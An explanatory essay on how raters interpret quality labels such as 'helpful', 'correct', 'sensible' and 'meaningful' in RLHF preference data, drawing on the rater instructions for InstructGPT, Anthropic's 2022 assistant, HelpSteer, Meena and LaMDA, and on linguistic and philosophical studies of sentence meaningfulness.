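# What labels such as helpful, correct and meaningful mean to the people who rate text

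## How a rater's label becomes a training signal

Companies that build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge machine-written answers. These people are called raters, though research papers also call them annotators, labellers and crowdworkers. A label is a word that names a quality, such as "helpful", "correct" or "coherent". Raters either score an answer for that quality or pick the answer that has more of it. Developers then use these judgements to change how the model writes.

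The labels are ordinary English words that raters knew before they took the job. The company that orders the ratings usually defines them in written instructions. It is hard to tell whether raters follow those definitions or their own, because a finished rating looks the same either way. This raises the questions of whether raters use the labels as the instructions define them and, if they don't, whether that changes the trained model.

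### From one choice to a trained model

Suppose a user writes, "I have an exam tomorrow and I can't sleep. What's going on?" One response is informative but curt: "Stress raises cortisol, which keeps you alert. Caffeine has a half-life of about five hours, so part of this afternoon's coffee is still in your blood." Another is warm but vague, telling the user that this sounds really hard, that lots of people have nights like it, and that it might help to unwind a little. A rater sees the two side by side, is asked to pick the more helpful one, and chooses the curt one.

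When a rater clicks on the response they prefer, the system records the prompt, both responses and which one won. Many such records make up preference data. If the rater chose a curt response over a warm one, the record doesn't show why. The rater may have valued the curt response's facts or its brevity, or found the warm one patronising.

Developers use preference data to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. They adjust it until the responses raters chose tend to score higher than the ones they passed over. The reward model can then score responses no rater has read. In the last stage, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure shifts the language model towards responses that score well. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If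 raters keep choosing curt, factual responses, the language model shifts towards writing them, and a student who asks about caffeine gets a short answer.

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explains that the method is appealing because it suits goals that are hard to specify. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to the sleepless student, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer, so training uses that preference in place of the formula. Lambert points out that because the preference is only a comparison, the chosen answer need not be correct, and sometimes both answers are wrong.

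A small group of people can supply the labels for a great deal of training. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, which OpenAI built with a team of about 40 contractors. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the contractors ranked between four and nine responses at once to save time. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and the reward model's training set covered some 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the model learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their raters and researchers. They also pointed out that the raters had not written most of the prompts and had to guess what the user wanted. A rater could therefore apply the label exactly as instructed and still misjudge what would have helped.

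RLHF no longer dominates the later stages of training as it did in early 2023. Developers now also train models directly on whether an answer is right when a computer can check it, as in mathematics or code. They still use human choices as well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, lists "preference selection" among the jobs its crowd workers do. Other models now also supply many preference judgements, and Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown. Nobody outside the companies can therefore measure how much one rater's interpretation of "helpful" affects a current chatbot.

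### Choices, overall scores and separate scores

Choosing between two responses, as in the sleepless student's case, is the simplest form of rating. In many projects, raters also indicate how strong their preference is. For *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a public dataset of more than 40,000 compared pairs from the chip maker NVIDIA, raters had six options, from "response 1 is much better" to "response 2 is much better", and could also reject both. They also wrote a sentence or two justifying their choice. Developers can discard much of this detail before training. An early Anthropic project recorded preferences on an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that its developers reduced the answers to a winner and a loser for the reward model.

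A rater can instead give each response an overall score. Ouyang and colleagues had raters score general quality from 1 to 7 when they evaluated their models. On that scale, a rater might give the curt response a 5 and the warm one a 4. A rater who thinks neither is much good might give both a 3, an opinion that a choice between the two would not record.

The most detailed form gives each label its own score. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier dataset in the same series, has scores from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Ouyang and colleagues used yes-or-no labels alongside their overall score, such as whether a response made something up or gave harmful advice.

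Raters who give separate scores see the word "helpfulness" on the screen and must give it a number. When raters only choose between responses, the word may appear only in the instructions, and each rater decides alone how far a warm tone makes up for missing facts. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep scores as supplementary data, so much of this weighing goes unrecorded.

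### One word, several constructs

Researchers who design psychological tests distinguish the quality they want to measure, which they call the construct, from the question they use to measure it. For example, the question "How helpful is this response, from 0 to 4?" is meant to measure the construct of helpfulness, in whatever sense the designers intend. But the same question can measure different constructs when different people answer it.

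*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on whether RLHF captures real preferences, uses "helpful" as its example. The word may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Of the student's two responses, the rater who wants information picks the curt one, and the rater who wants support picks the warm one. The rater who wants something to act on might pick either, because the curt response explains the problem but offers no step to take, while the warm one at least mentions unwinding. All three votes go into the data as answers to the same question, so a majority among them wouldn't show that a response was helpful in any particular sense.

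This problem is called a failure of measurement invariance. A question is invariant when it measures the same construct in every group that answers it. When it doesn't, an average across groups can mislead. Strictly, the term applies to groups, such as speakers of different languages or people of different ages, and the example stretches it to three individuals. The example is also only an illustration, and Ghafouri and colleagues did not count how many raters hold each interpretation. Their experiments address a related problem, whether one rater gives similar scores to similar items.

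Raters can also agree on what a label means but disagree about what is good, which looks the same in the data as a disagreement about meaning. Two raters may both understand "helpful" to cover information and comfort, but one cares more about comfort the night before an exam. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these two kinds of disagreement need opposite treatment. A developer might reasonably build models that adapt to each user if people want different things, but should fix the question if people have read it differently, because personalising a model to a misreading helps nobody.

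A rough way to tell whether two raters disagree about the word "helpful" or about what is valuable is to imagine telling them both, "By helpful we mean informative." That should settle a dispute about the word, but in a dispute about value, one rater would still object that information is the wrong thing to ask for.

The distinction is less clear in practice, because Ghafouri and colleagues also describe helpfulness as a set of trade-offs that raters weigh according to their values, which makes the same word an example of both problems. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, draw a similar distinction from a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on rating projects. They call a problem ambiguity when the instructions leave out something a rater needs, and subjectivity when the answer depends on the rater's own values or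 assumptions. Yet they suggest the same remedy for both, better instructions or a better set of labels. That remedy makes sense when a project wants raters to apply a fixed standard instead of their own values, but less so when it wants to learn what people prefer. RLHF projects often want some of each.

Misjudging the cause of low agreement also harms raters. Harvey and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which managers treated low agreement as carelessness, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and did not pay them. Where the instructions had caused the low agreement, new raters would have had the same problem.

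### What agreement figures can and cannot show

Rating projects usually defend their data by reporting how often raters agree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. That sounds high until one remembers that two people flipping coins over two responses would agree half the time. Hence the use of coefficients that allow for chance:

- Cohen's kappa takes the agreement that two raters reach beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have reached beyond chance, so that 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.
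- Krippendorff's alpha does the same job for any number of raters and most kinds of scale, and it tolerates missing ratings.
- Kendall's tau compares two rankings: leaving ties aside, it is the share of pairs that both put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

The correction for chance agreement can be large. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), pairs of raters made the same pick 72.1% of the time, almost exactly the InstructGPT figure, but kappa (in a version for more than two raters) was 0.421. By the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an acceptable kappa starts at about 0.6. Raw percentages are even more misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. If nearly every answer is "no", raters will nearly always agree, whether or not they are paying attention, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that kappa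 can then be close to zero despite high raw agreement.

Raters agree much more in some preference datasets than in others, partly because the datasets' makers clean them differently. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a kappa between individual raters of 0.389 in HelpSteer2 and 0.268 in another dataset. All the HelpSteer figures here use a weighted kappa, which penalizes a gap between 0 and 4 far more than a gap between 0 and 1. For helpfulness scores alone, *HelpSteer2* reports 0.465 at first and 0.706 after the vendor had reviewed every rating at least twice. Wang and colleagues reached 0.890 in the later HelpSteer dataset. They had three to five people rate each pair, kept the three ratings that agreed best, and dropped pairs on which even those three differed widely.

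The 0.890 therefore describes only the ratings left after filtering. Wang and colleagues list this filtering among the reasons for the high figure. They took large disagreement as a sign that a task was too subjective or that raters had missed something. Raters who understood "better" in different ways would produce the same disagreement, and the filter would remove the evidence of those differences along with the noise.

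Even honest, unfiltered agreement would not settle what raters mean. If the instructions define "helpful" as informative but every rater reads it as supportive, they will all choose the warm response to the student. Their agreement will be perfect, and every label will be wrong by the written standard. Harvey and colleagues and *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) both make the general point that a team can agree completely while sharing a misconception. Agreement is evidence of what measurement specialists call reliability, meaning that a measurement comes out the same when repeated. It does not establish validity, meaning that the measurement captures what it was intended to capture.

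Raters can also agree on which response is more helpful while interpreting the word differently. If the warm response were replaced with one that is rude, false and useless, raters who take "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or actionable would all choose the curt response. Agreement would be excellent in a dataset full of such easy pairs, but it wouldn't show what raters mean by "helpful".

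Testing the same rater twice does not reveal whether raters understand a label differently. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will answer consistently, and Ghafouri and colleagues stress that consistency checks miss this kind of difference. Such checks are also rare. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers reporting one, out of more than 80,000 in the main archive of computational linguistics.

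Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on ratings from four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for raters they had learned from, so the raters' idea of a good response mostly carried over from one group to another. But all the raters had passed the same screening test and worked from the same instructions, and the comparison cannot show whether their shared understanding matched those instructions. If it did not, a reward model would learn the shared misreading just as easily. Misreadings that differ between raters may partly cancel out over many ratings, but a shared one would not, and the trained model would learn it as part of being "helpful".

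"Meaningful" is mostly a label from experiments in linguistics, psychology and philosophy, where participants judge whether a sentence means anything or makes sense. Preference datasets seldom use it. The closest of the five HelpSteer2 labels is coherence. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a follow-up that analysed raters' written reasons, groups coherence with clarity. A rater scoring coherence sees the user's request and the whole response, whereas a participant in a sentence experiment often sees only one sentence, so applying the experiments' findings to raters is an inference.

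## What rater instructions say the labels mean

In 2022 OpenAI and Anthropic each described how they had instructed the people who rated their chatbots. OpenAI defined its labels and set rules for weighing one against another. Anthropic mostly let the raters decide these things themselves, although it gave them more guidance than its summary of the project suggests.

### Anthropic and the raters' own intuitions

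Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, wrote that they did not aim to prescribe what "helpful" and "harmless" mean, and for the most part let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. They wanted to test a training technique, and hoped that a large, varied set of judgements would work about as well as a smaller, carefully checked one. Crowdworkers chatted with a model about anything they liked, saw two responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful response.

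Anthropic's raters wrote the requests themselves, while OpenAI's raters mostly had to guess what other people wanted. A rater who can't sleep before an exam knows whether facts or comfort would help, but one who invented the problem to fill a shift has no real need to judge the response against.

Anthropic made honesty a condition of helpfulness by telling raters that "lying isn't helpful". But Bai and colleagues did not expect raters to do much fact-checking, and they noticed that raters often preferred responses with web links that didn't work.

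The detailed instructions in the paper's appendix are much stricter. Anthropic asks raters to check plausible factual claims, to distrust links and statistics, and never to reward a false statement. In one example, a user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. Anthropic rejects an answer with a made-up statistic and bad advice, and another in which the chatbot claims to have a son who is good with animals. It praises an answer that recommends a slow introduction and consulting a vet if things go wrong. The basic instructions popped up on raters' screens, but raters had to follow a link to see these examples, so some may never have read them. The researchers also talked with about 30 regular raters every day in a group chat, where they discussed difficult cases.

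Even Anthropic's more detailed instructions don't settle whether a warm or a curt response is better for the student who writes, "I have an exam tomorrow and I can't sleep. What's going on?" Anthropic told raters that help with a difficult personal situation might involve empathy, but that someone who asks for something practical just wants a concise response. The student's message fits both descriptions, so two raters can follow the instructions and choose different responses.

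The researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a level of agreement they called poor. Loose definitions may be part of the reason. The sample also seems to have been unusually hard, since the reward model scored several percentage points lower on it than on the rest of the test data.

### OpenAI's definitions and its rules for conflicts

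Ouyang and colleagues told raters that a helpful output should "follow the user's intention, and help the user solve their task". This defines "helpful" partly by "help", but the examples listed under it are more specific. In them, a helpful response uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask, even if they asked it badly. It also asks for clarification when an instruction is too confusing, and doesn't assume that "football" means American football.

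OpenAI's instructions defined "truthful" output as accurate and not misleading. A summary could not include details missing from the original text. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, the response had to reject the premise rather than say "It's not totally clear." "Harmless" output could not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, or damage property, the environment or institutions. Bad real-world advice also counted as harmful, so a wrong medicine dose would be both untruthful and harmful.

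OpenAI told raters which labels took priority when they conflicted. For most tasks, raters had to rate the more truthful and harmless output above the more helpful one. They could put the more helpful output first only if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task was not in a high-stakes field such as medicine, law or lending. If two outputs were about equally helpful but flawed in different ways, raters had to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the end user, or mark a tie if they couldn't tell. For borderline cases, OpenAI suggested that raters favour the output they would rather get from a customer assistant helping them with the task.

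These rules come from the instructions for the final evaluations. When the same project collected its training data, raters had the opposite priority, with helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues explain that putting safety first in training would have meant teaching the model when to refuse a request, which they left for later work. The reward model's training labels therefore came from people who had put helpfulness first, though readers of the published definitions could easily conclude that it learned to put truth first.

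All 19 raters who answered a survey about the job agreed that the instructions made clear what they had to do, 11 of them strongly. This suggests the instructions were clearly written, but two raters could both find them clear and still read "helpful" differently. OpenAI also hired a second group without screening them. These raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, a few percentage points more than the screened raters, so the screening probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's raters agreed as often as they did.

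### Five scores in HelpSteer

The NVIDIA team behind the HelpSteer datasets disliked leaving helpfulness to the rater. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, called the use of unexplained preferences "intellectually unsatisfying" and warned that a model trained on them might simply learn to write longer answers. They had about 200 raters in the United States score each response from 0 to 4 on the five labels that HelpSteer2 later kept. The raters first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample responses. In paraphrase, the definitions were:

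- **Helpfulness:** how useful and helpful the response is overall.
- **Correctness:** the response is factual, with no mistakes or inventions, and covers everything the instruction required.
- **Coherence:** the response is consistent in content and style, a reader can follow it, and it doesn't repeat itself.
- **Complexity:** where the language falls between words a child would understand and those an expert would use.
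- **Verbosity:** where the response falls between terse and long-winded, given what the prompt called for.

The definition of helpfulness is circular, but the score descriptions add some content. A response that fits the spirit of the request gets a 4, and one that misses its essence gets a 0. In effect, "helpful" means giving users what they wanted, which the rater still has to work out. This is close to OpenAI's definition.

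Correctness has a different problem, because it combines accuracy and completeness in one score. Suppose a user asks for the capitals of Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Finland, and the response is "Oslo and Stockholm." Both capitals are right, but half the answer is missing. A score of 3 allows only a small amount of missing information. A 2 is for a mixture of correct and incorrect information, and this response contains no errors. A 1 is for responses that are mostly wrong or incomplete, and this one is exactly half complete. A 2 seems the natural compromise. The response "Oslo, Stockholm, Aarhus and Turku" also earns a 2, because it covers all four countries but gets two of them wrong. Training on these scores treats the two responses as equally correct, even though the second gives the user two false beliefs and the first leaves the user aware of what is missing.

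Wang and colleagues gave raters an example of an accurate but incomplete answer. The task was to summarise a paragraph about blue light in two sentences. One response only copied the opening sentence, which is true, and the guidelines give it 1 for correctness, 0 for helpfulness and a full 4 for coherence. Raters could learn from this to mark down an answer that leaves out most of the task nearly as much as a wrong one. The example doesn't help much with the capitals, where half the task is done.

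Another response in the same example gets a 4 for correctness, although it says eye damage comes especially from "prolonged exposure" to screens. The original paragraph doesn't mention how long anyone looks at a screen. Under OpenAI's definition of truthful, a summary may not add details, so this response should lose marks. The HelpSteer definition also rules out invention, and a rater studying the example couldn't tell whether its designers missed the addition or thought it too small to matter.

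Complexity also has two senses. In the body of the paper it means intellectual depth, judged by whether writing the response required expertise, but the short definition for raters is about vocabulary and sentence structure. A physicist's explanation of gravity for ten-year-olds might score high in the first sense and low in the second. The score descriptions combine the two, so a 3 requires both sophisticated vocabulary and content that an average adult couldn't have written.

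HelpSteer3 also gave raters checkboxes for specific faults, which are narrower than a score. Two raters who can't agree whether half a list of capitals deserves a 1 or a 2 could both tick a box marked "incomplete", though it would take an experiment to show whether such boxes improve the data. OpenAI had earlier asked its raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because raters had to speculate about how someone might use the text. It likewise switched to narrower questions, such as whether the output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

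### "Sensible" and "fluent"

HelpSteer's lowest coherence score is for a response in which the reader can find no clear meaning or sensible message. In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) had raters judge whether each reply from Google's chatbot Meena made sense in the conversation. The instructions told raters to use common sense and to answer "does not make sense" if anything seemed confusing, illogical, out of context or factually wrong.

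Because of the last item on that list, the Meena instructions count "Paris is the capital of Germany" as not making sense. But a reader has to understand the sentence to know that it is false, and most people would probably call it wrong rather than senseless. A low score could therefore mean that a chatbot produced gibberish or that it got facts wrong.

A reply could also be labelled sensible without saying anything of substance. Adiwardana and colleagues built a trivial bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters labelled 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a chatbot of the time. The researchers therefore also asked raters whether each reply was specific to the conversation, and the trivial bot scored zero on that question.

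The researchers settled on these two questions after several rounds of pilot studies, partly because raters found them easy to understand. Even so, raters agreed on sensibleness only 76% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.42, and on specificity 66% of the time, with an alpha of 0.30. Some of the disagreement may arise because one label covers four different faults, but the study doesn't separate them.

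Google used the label "sensible" again two years later in *LaMDA* (2022), a paper on its next chatbot. The paper defines a sensible response as one that makes sense in context and doesn't contradict anything said earlier. This definition doesn't mention factual errors, which the developers measured separately as "groundedness", the share of responses with claims about the world that authoritative sources can support. A comparison of Meena's and LaMDA's sensibleness scores would therefore have to allow for the change in what the word covered. If a rater did not find a response sensible, the developers counted it as neither specific nor interesting without asking the rater about those qualities. When LaMDA ranked its own candidate replies, predicted sensibleness had three times the weight of specificity or interestingness.

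The meaning of "fluent" has varied even more. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 165 papers in which people had judged computer-generated text. The papers contained 478 evaluations under 204 names. The reviewers grouped these by what each seemed to measure and counted 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" was used for 15 of them, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022). A narrower survey, *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots* (2021), found that nearly half the uses of "fluency" actually concerned grammar or naturalness.

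These counts are estimates. For 279 of the 478 evaluations, the papers didn't define the quality, and for 311 they didn't print the question that raters answered, so Howcroft and colleagues often had to infer what a study had measured. When they tested their grouping, even the five reviewers who agreed best reached an agreement score (alpha) of only 0.25. The raters in the original studies may have had good definitions that the papers left out, but a reader who sees that one system beat another on fluency usually can't find out what the raters were judging.

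A small change in a label's definition can determine whether raters should consider meaning. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024), which tests language models as raters, uses several definitions of fluency. The short one requires sentences to be grammatical and well written, and a longer one also requires "clear meanings". A rater using the short definition could pass "The invoice slept under its cousin's altitude" because it is grammatical, but a rater using the longer one should not, because its meaning is unclear.

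### One false claim under each set of instructions

To see the differences, suppose a chatbot gives the sleepless student a kind, well-written answer but adds that caffeine leaves the body within an hour, and the rater notices that this is false.

| Project | What the false claim does to the rating |
|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues, training data | The answer is less truthful, but helpfulness comes first, so it can still win |
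| Ouyang and colleagues, final evaluations | The answer should usually lose to one that is true |
| Bai and colleagues | The claim makes the answer less helpful |
| Wang and colleagues, HelpSteer | Correctness falls, and the rater decides whether helpfulness falls with it |
| Adiwardana and colleagues, Meena | The answer "does not make sense" |
| *LaMDA* | The answer can be sensible but not helpful |

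LaMDA's raters used the strictest definition of "helpful". They checked the information with a search system and counted a response as helpful only if it was correct and they also found it useful. HelpSteer's raters, by contrast, may give the same response 3 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness. A researcher who pools "helpfulness" ratings from several such projects is therefore combining answers to different questions, even if every rater followed the instructions.

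### Whose meaning should count

A rater might pick the warm response because they take "helpful" to mean supportive, even though the instructions define it as informative. Whether that is a mistake depends on why the developer asked for the rating. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes three roles that raters can play: extension, evidence and authority.

In the extension role, raters stand in for the developers, who don't have time to judge every response. A good rater gives the answer the developers would have given. The supportive reading is then an error, and the developers can overrule it without finding fault with the rater's reasoning. Coyne places InstructGPT in this role because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. The researchers also favoured applicants who agreed with them, with a rough cut-off of 75% agreement on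 some tests.

Raters who provide evidence tell developers something the developers don't already know. What counts as an error depends on what the evidence is about. A rater's private idea of "correct" doesn't help establish whether a dose of medicine is correct, but the supportive reading of "helpful" may be useful to a developer who wants to know what ordinary users find helpful, provided that enough users share it. Coyne places the raters in Anthropic's 2022 project in this group because the project let them interpret the labels and didn't select them for agreeing with its researchers.

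Authority is the least familiar of the three. The raters act like a small legislature, and their decision counts because of whom they represent, even if the developers think it is wrong. They may decide what "helpful" should mean for the chatbot, and their reading can legitimately differ from the developers' as long as it is a reasonable view of the word. Taking "helpful" to mean "short" would not qualify. Coyne also argues that a lone rater lacks this authority, and that a group has it only if it is random or representative of the public and the developer has agreed to give it that power.

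Neither of the 2022 projects met those conditions. Of the 19 OpenAI raters who answered the survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Anthropic recruited its main raters in the United States, and about 20 people produced some 80% of the data while it was choosing which raters to keep. Neither company promised to accept the raters' verdict on what its labels mean, so a rater who quietly redefined "helpful" might have supplied useful evidence but had no authority to decide what the label meant.

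Coyne acknowledges that his categories are neater than the instructions. He complains that OpenAI's raters had to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without being told whether to apply company policy, their own views or the community's standards. He suspects that such vagueness explains some of the low agreement in the field. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to consider which output they would rather receive. This supports his complaint, because it appeals to the raters' own preferences in a project that he classes as an extension of the researchers' preferences. Anthropic blurred the roles in the opposite way, because its researchers wanted raters' independent judgement but discussed hard cases with them.

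How a developer should treat disagreement also depends on the raters' role. Discarding the ratings that agree least with the others, as the HelpSteer3 team did, makes sense if raters are extending the designers' judgement or reporting facts. If raters have the authority to decide what counts as helpful, the same filter discards votes. But even counting every vote doesn't show what the group wants "helpful" to mean if its members read the word differently. The group would have to agree on a definition first, or vote on information and support separately.

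Coyne recommends something like the second course for RLHF in general, with developers splitting the rating task into separate qualities and choosing the role that suits each, for example evidence for factual accuracy and extension for tone. This works only if raters can judge each quality separately. "Safe RLHF", which describes a method that collects separate preferences for helpfulness and harmlessness, reports that crowdworkers could find separated preference dimensions hard to grasp. For instance, a rater judging helpfulness while ignoring harm must give high marks to clear and accurate instructions for something dangerous, which few people would call helpful outside the rating task.

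## How people decide that a sentence is meaningful

Raters for Meena and HelpSteer judged whether a text made sense or had a clear meaning, but had no instructions on how hard to look for one. Most sentences have an obvious meaning, but "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" doesn't. In a recent experiment, raters first gave that sentence the lowest possible score for making sense, then gave it 6 out of 7 after reading a description of lightning flashes that made the objects in a portrait appear to run.

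### The search for an interpretation

The thunderstorm example suggests how people may answer when asked whether a sentence makes sense. They start with the usual senses of the words, combined as the grammar requires. If that gives them a situation they recognise, they say yes at once. Otherwise, they try a rarer sense of a word, a metaphor, a joke, a fairy tale, or a conversation in which somebody might say it. They say yes if one of these fits and no if they give up. If they rated the sentence from 1 to 7 instead, the score would show how easily they found an interpretation.

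If people call a sentence meaningful when they can find a meaning for it, their ratings depend on their imagination and patience as well as the sentence. Two people who know the same English can disagree because one stopped looking sooner, and a "no" shows only that the reader didn't find a meaning. *The empirical base of linguistics* (Schütze, 2019), a survey of research on judgements about sentences, describes an experiment by Milne in which 47 people read "The prime number few" and had to say whether it was a complete sentence. All 47 called it a fragment. It is complete if "the prime" means people in their prime and "number" is a verb, but nobody found that reading because "prime number" is such a familiar phrase.

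A rater could mean other things by "meaningful". If it meant grammatical, the linguist Noam Chomsky's famous example "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" would pass. If it meant plausible, "A plane entered a car" would fail, though it is easy to picture a child pushing a toy plane through a car window. If it meant "not absurdly false", "2 + 2 = 5" would fail, as false statements did under Meena's instructions. People also call a conversation or a poem meaningful when they find it deep, and by that standard "The bus is late" would fail too.

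One way to tell these readings apart is to give people a context. A story about toys makes "A plane entered a car" easier to interpret without changing its grammar or making it more likely that a real plane will enter a real car. The sentence's rating should therefore rise if people are searching for an interpretation.

### Whether "The number two is blue" has a meaning

Philosophers call sentences such as "The number two is blue" category mistakes, because they seem to apply a word to the wrong kind of thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes* traces the name to Gilbert Ryle, who held that such sentences are grammatical but meaningless. Ryle hoped to get rid of old philosophical problems, such as how the mind relates to the body, by showing that they rested on category mistakes. By 1954 the view that category mistakes are meaningless was so widespread that Arthur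 Prior complained that anyone who thought them merely false had to count as a heretic. W. V. Quine also dismissed the view, calling it in 1960 "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". Most linguists still seem to accept it.

The philosopher Ofra Magidor and others make strong arguments that category mistakes, such as "The number two is blue", have meanings. The view that they are meaningless is intuitive, because "The number two is blue" seems wrong in a different way from "2 + 2 = 5", which hardly anyone would call meaningless.

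One argument that category mistakes have meaning uses sentences like "The thing I am thinking about is green." This is an ordinary remark if the speaker is thinking about a pen and a category mistake if the speaker is thinking about the number two. The sentence means the same in both cases, and a listener can understand it without knowing which case it is. So it has a meaning even when it is a category mistake. Someone who thinks category mistakes are meaningless could reply that the sentence has a meaning but makes no claim when the speaker is thinking about a number, but they would then be giving up the idea that it is meaningless.

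Another argument is that "Jane dreamt that her toothbrush is pregnant" is a good report of a dream. If the meaning of a sentence is built from the meanings of its parts, then "her toothbrush is pregnant" must be meaningful too.

The same idea creates a difficulty for Ryle's side. Any theory of meaning needs a general rule for combining a subject with a description, so that it can explain sentences like "The desk is green" and "Two is prime". But that rule also gives "Two is green" a meaning. Ryle's defenders therefore need a rule that gives a meaning to every ordinary sentence and to no category mistake. Such a rule may be possible, since meaningful words in a grammatical order do not necessarily form a meaningful sentence.

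Metaphor is a further problem. A critic who says "The poem is pregnant" may mean that the poem is full of ideas. On a common account of metaphor, listeners start from the literal meaning, see that the speaker can't intend it, and work out what else the speaker might mean. This account requires the sentence to have a literal meaning. Some rival accounts build the metaphor from the meanings of individual words or phrases, so this argument depends more than the others on a disputed theory.

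If category mistakes have meanings, something else must explain why they sound odd. Magidor argues that they presuppose something the listener doesn't accept. Just as "George stopped smoking" presupposes that George used to smoke, "The number two is blue" presupposes that the number two has a colour. The encyclopedia's best example is "The priest is pregnant", which sounds bizarre to people who assume that all priests are men but ordinary to people whose church ordains women.

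This explanation fits well with the idea that readers search for an interpretation, because context can change what they take for granted. Some people with synaesthesia see each digit in its own colour. To a reader who knows the speaker has synaesthesia, "The number two is blue" is ordinary information.

The dispute also shows why a rater's "no" is hard to interpret. Philosophers are asking whether a sentence like "The number two is blue" has any meaning at all. A rater who says it makes no sense may agree with Ryle that it has none, or may understand it well enough to explain what is wrong with it and mean only that it is a silly thing to say. Counting such answers wouldn't settle the philosophical question.

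### Early experiments on lay judgements

In 1960 Maclay and Sleator read sentences aloud to 21 people and asked whether each was grammatical, meaningful and ordinary. According to Schütze, the researchers apparently didn't explain these words. Significantly more people called sentences like Chomsky's grammatical than called them meaningful, so the participants weren't treating the two words as synonyms. But they called those sentences grammatical only half the time, and three of the 21 thought that "Label break to calmed about and" was grammatical.

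Vetter, Volovecky and Howell reused the sentences in 1979 and asked their high-school-aged participants how they had judged them. To decide whether a sentence was "meaningful", some had considered whether they could rearrange the words to make sense, or whether the sentence was "true or something that could happen". Others mentioned pauses and how the sentence sounded, or a resemblance to German word order. Rearranging the words and imagining what could happen both look like attempts to find an interpretation, although the second also involves plausibility and truth. Listening for pauses doesn't seem to involve looking for an interpretation. These are a few remarks from one group of teenagers, but they show that participants in the same experiment understood "meaningful" in different ways.

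In a 1970 study by Danks and Glucksberg, people rated sentences on a ten-point scale for one quality each, again without definitions. Ratings of meaningfulness were related to ratings of familiarity but not to ratings of grammaticality. The search account could explain this, since people already know a situation that fits a familiar sentence. But they may equally have judged by familiarity without searching for a situation.

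Steinberg, also in 1970, had 28 people sort 156 sentences of the form "The man is a sheep" into four kinds, and told them to consider only literal meanings. Pollio and Smith (1979), in *Sense and nonsense in thinking about anomaly and metaphor*, give his examples: informative ("The dog is a poodle"), redundant ("The tulip is a flower"), contradictory ("The dog is a cat") and anomalous ("The mountain is a frog"). The participants put the sentences he regarded as anomalous into the anomalous group 80% of the time.

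Pollio and Smith wondered how much of this agreement came from the lack of a metaphorical group. They first repeated the experiment with 20 students, who chose the anomalous group for those sentences 85% of the time. They then gave 20 other students a fifth group, metaphorical sentences, with examples such as "The car is a lemon". For the same sentences, these students chose the anomalous group 59% of the time and the metaphorical group 20% of the time.

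Six of the students put no more than two of the 156 sentences in the new group, while seven put at least 29 there. Even with the same instructions and examples, one student could read "The man is a sheep" as nonsense and another as an insult.

Even the seven students who used the metaphor group most called half of Steinberg's anomalous sentences anomalous. Of the anomalous sentences that students accepted as metaphors, 70% described a human as an animal. Students may have learned that pattern from "The man is a wolf", one of the five examples of metaphor. But English speakers also often call each other animals, and it is harder to think of an occasion to say "The chair is a spouse".

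The extra group also seemed to affect sentences that had nothing to do with metaphor. Students sorted 79% of the informative sentences as Steinberg had intended when they had four groups, but only 65% when they had five. The two experiments used different students, with only 20 in each, but the result suggests that adding a label can change how people use the others.

### How far readers search

People may decide whether a sentence is meaningful before they have finished interpreting it. Schütze reports a 1972 study in which Mistler-Lachman timed people as they judged whether sentences were meaningful. When people read for comprehension, an ambiguous sentence slows them down and a helpful context speeds them up, but neither effect appeared when they gave quick yes-or-no judgements of meaningfulness. Mistler-Lachman concluded that they had not fully interpreted the sentences and had relied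 on an "awareness of the potential for interpretation".

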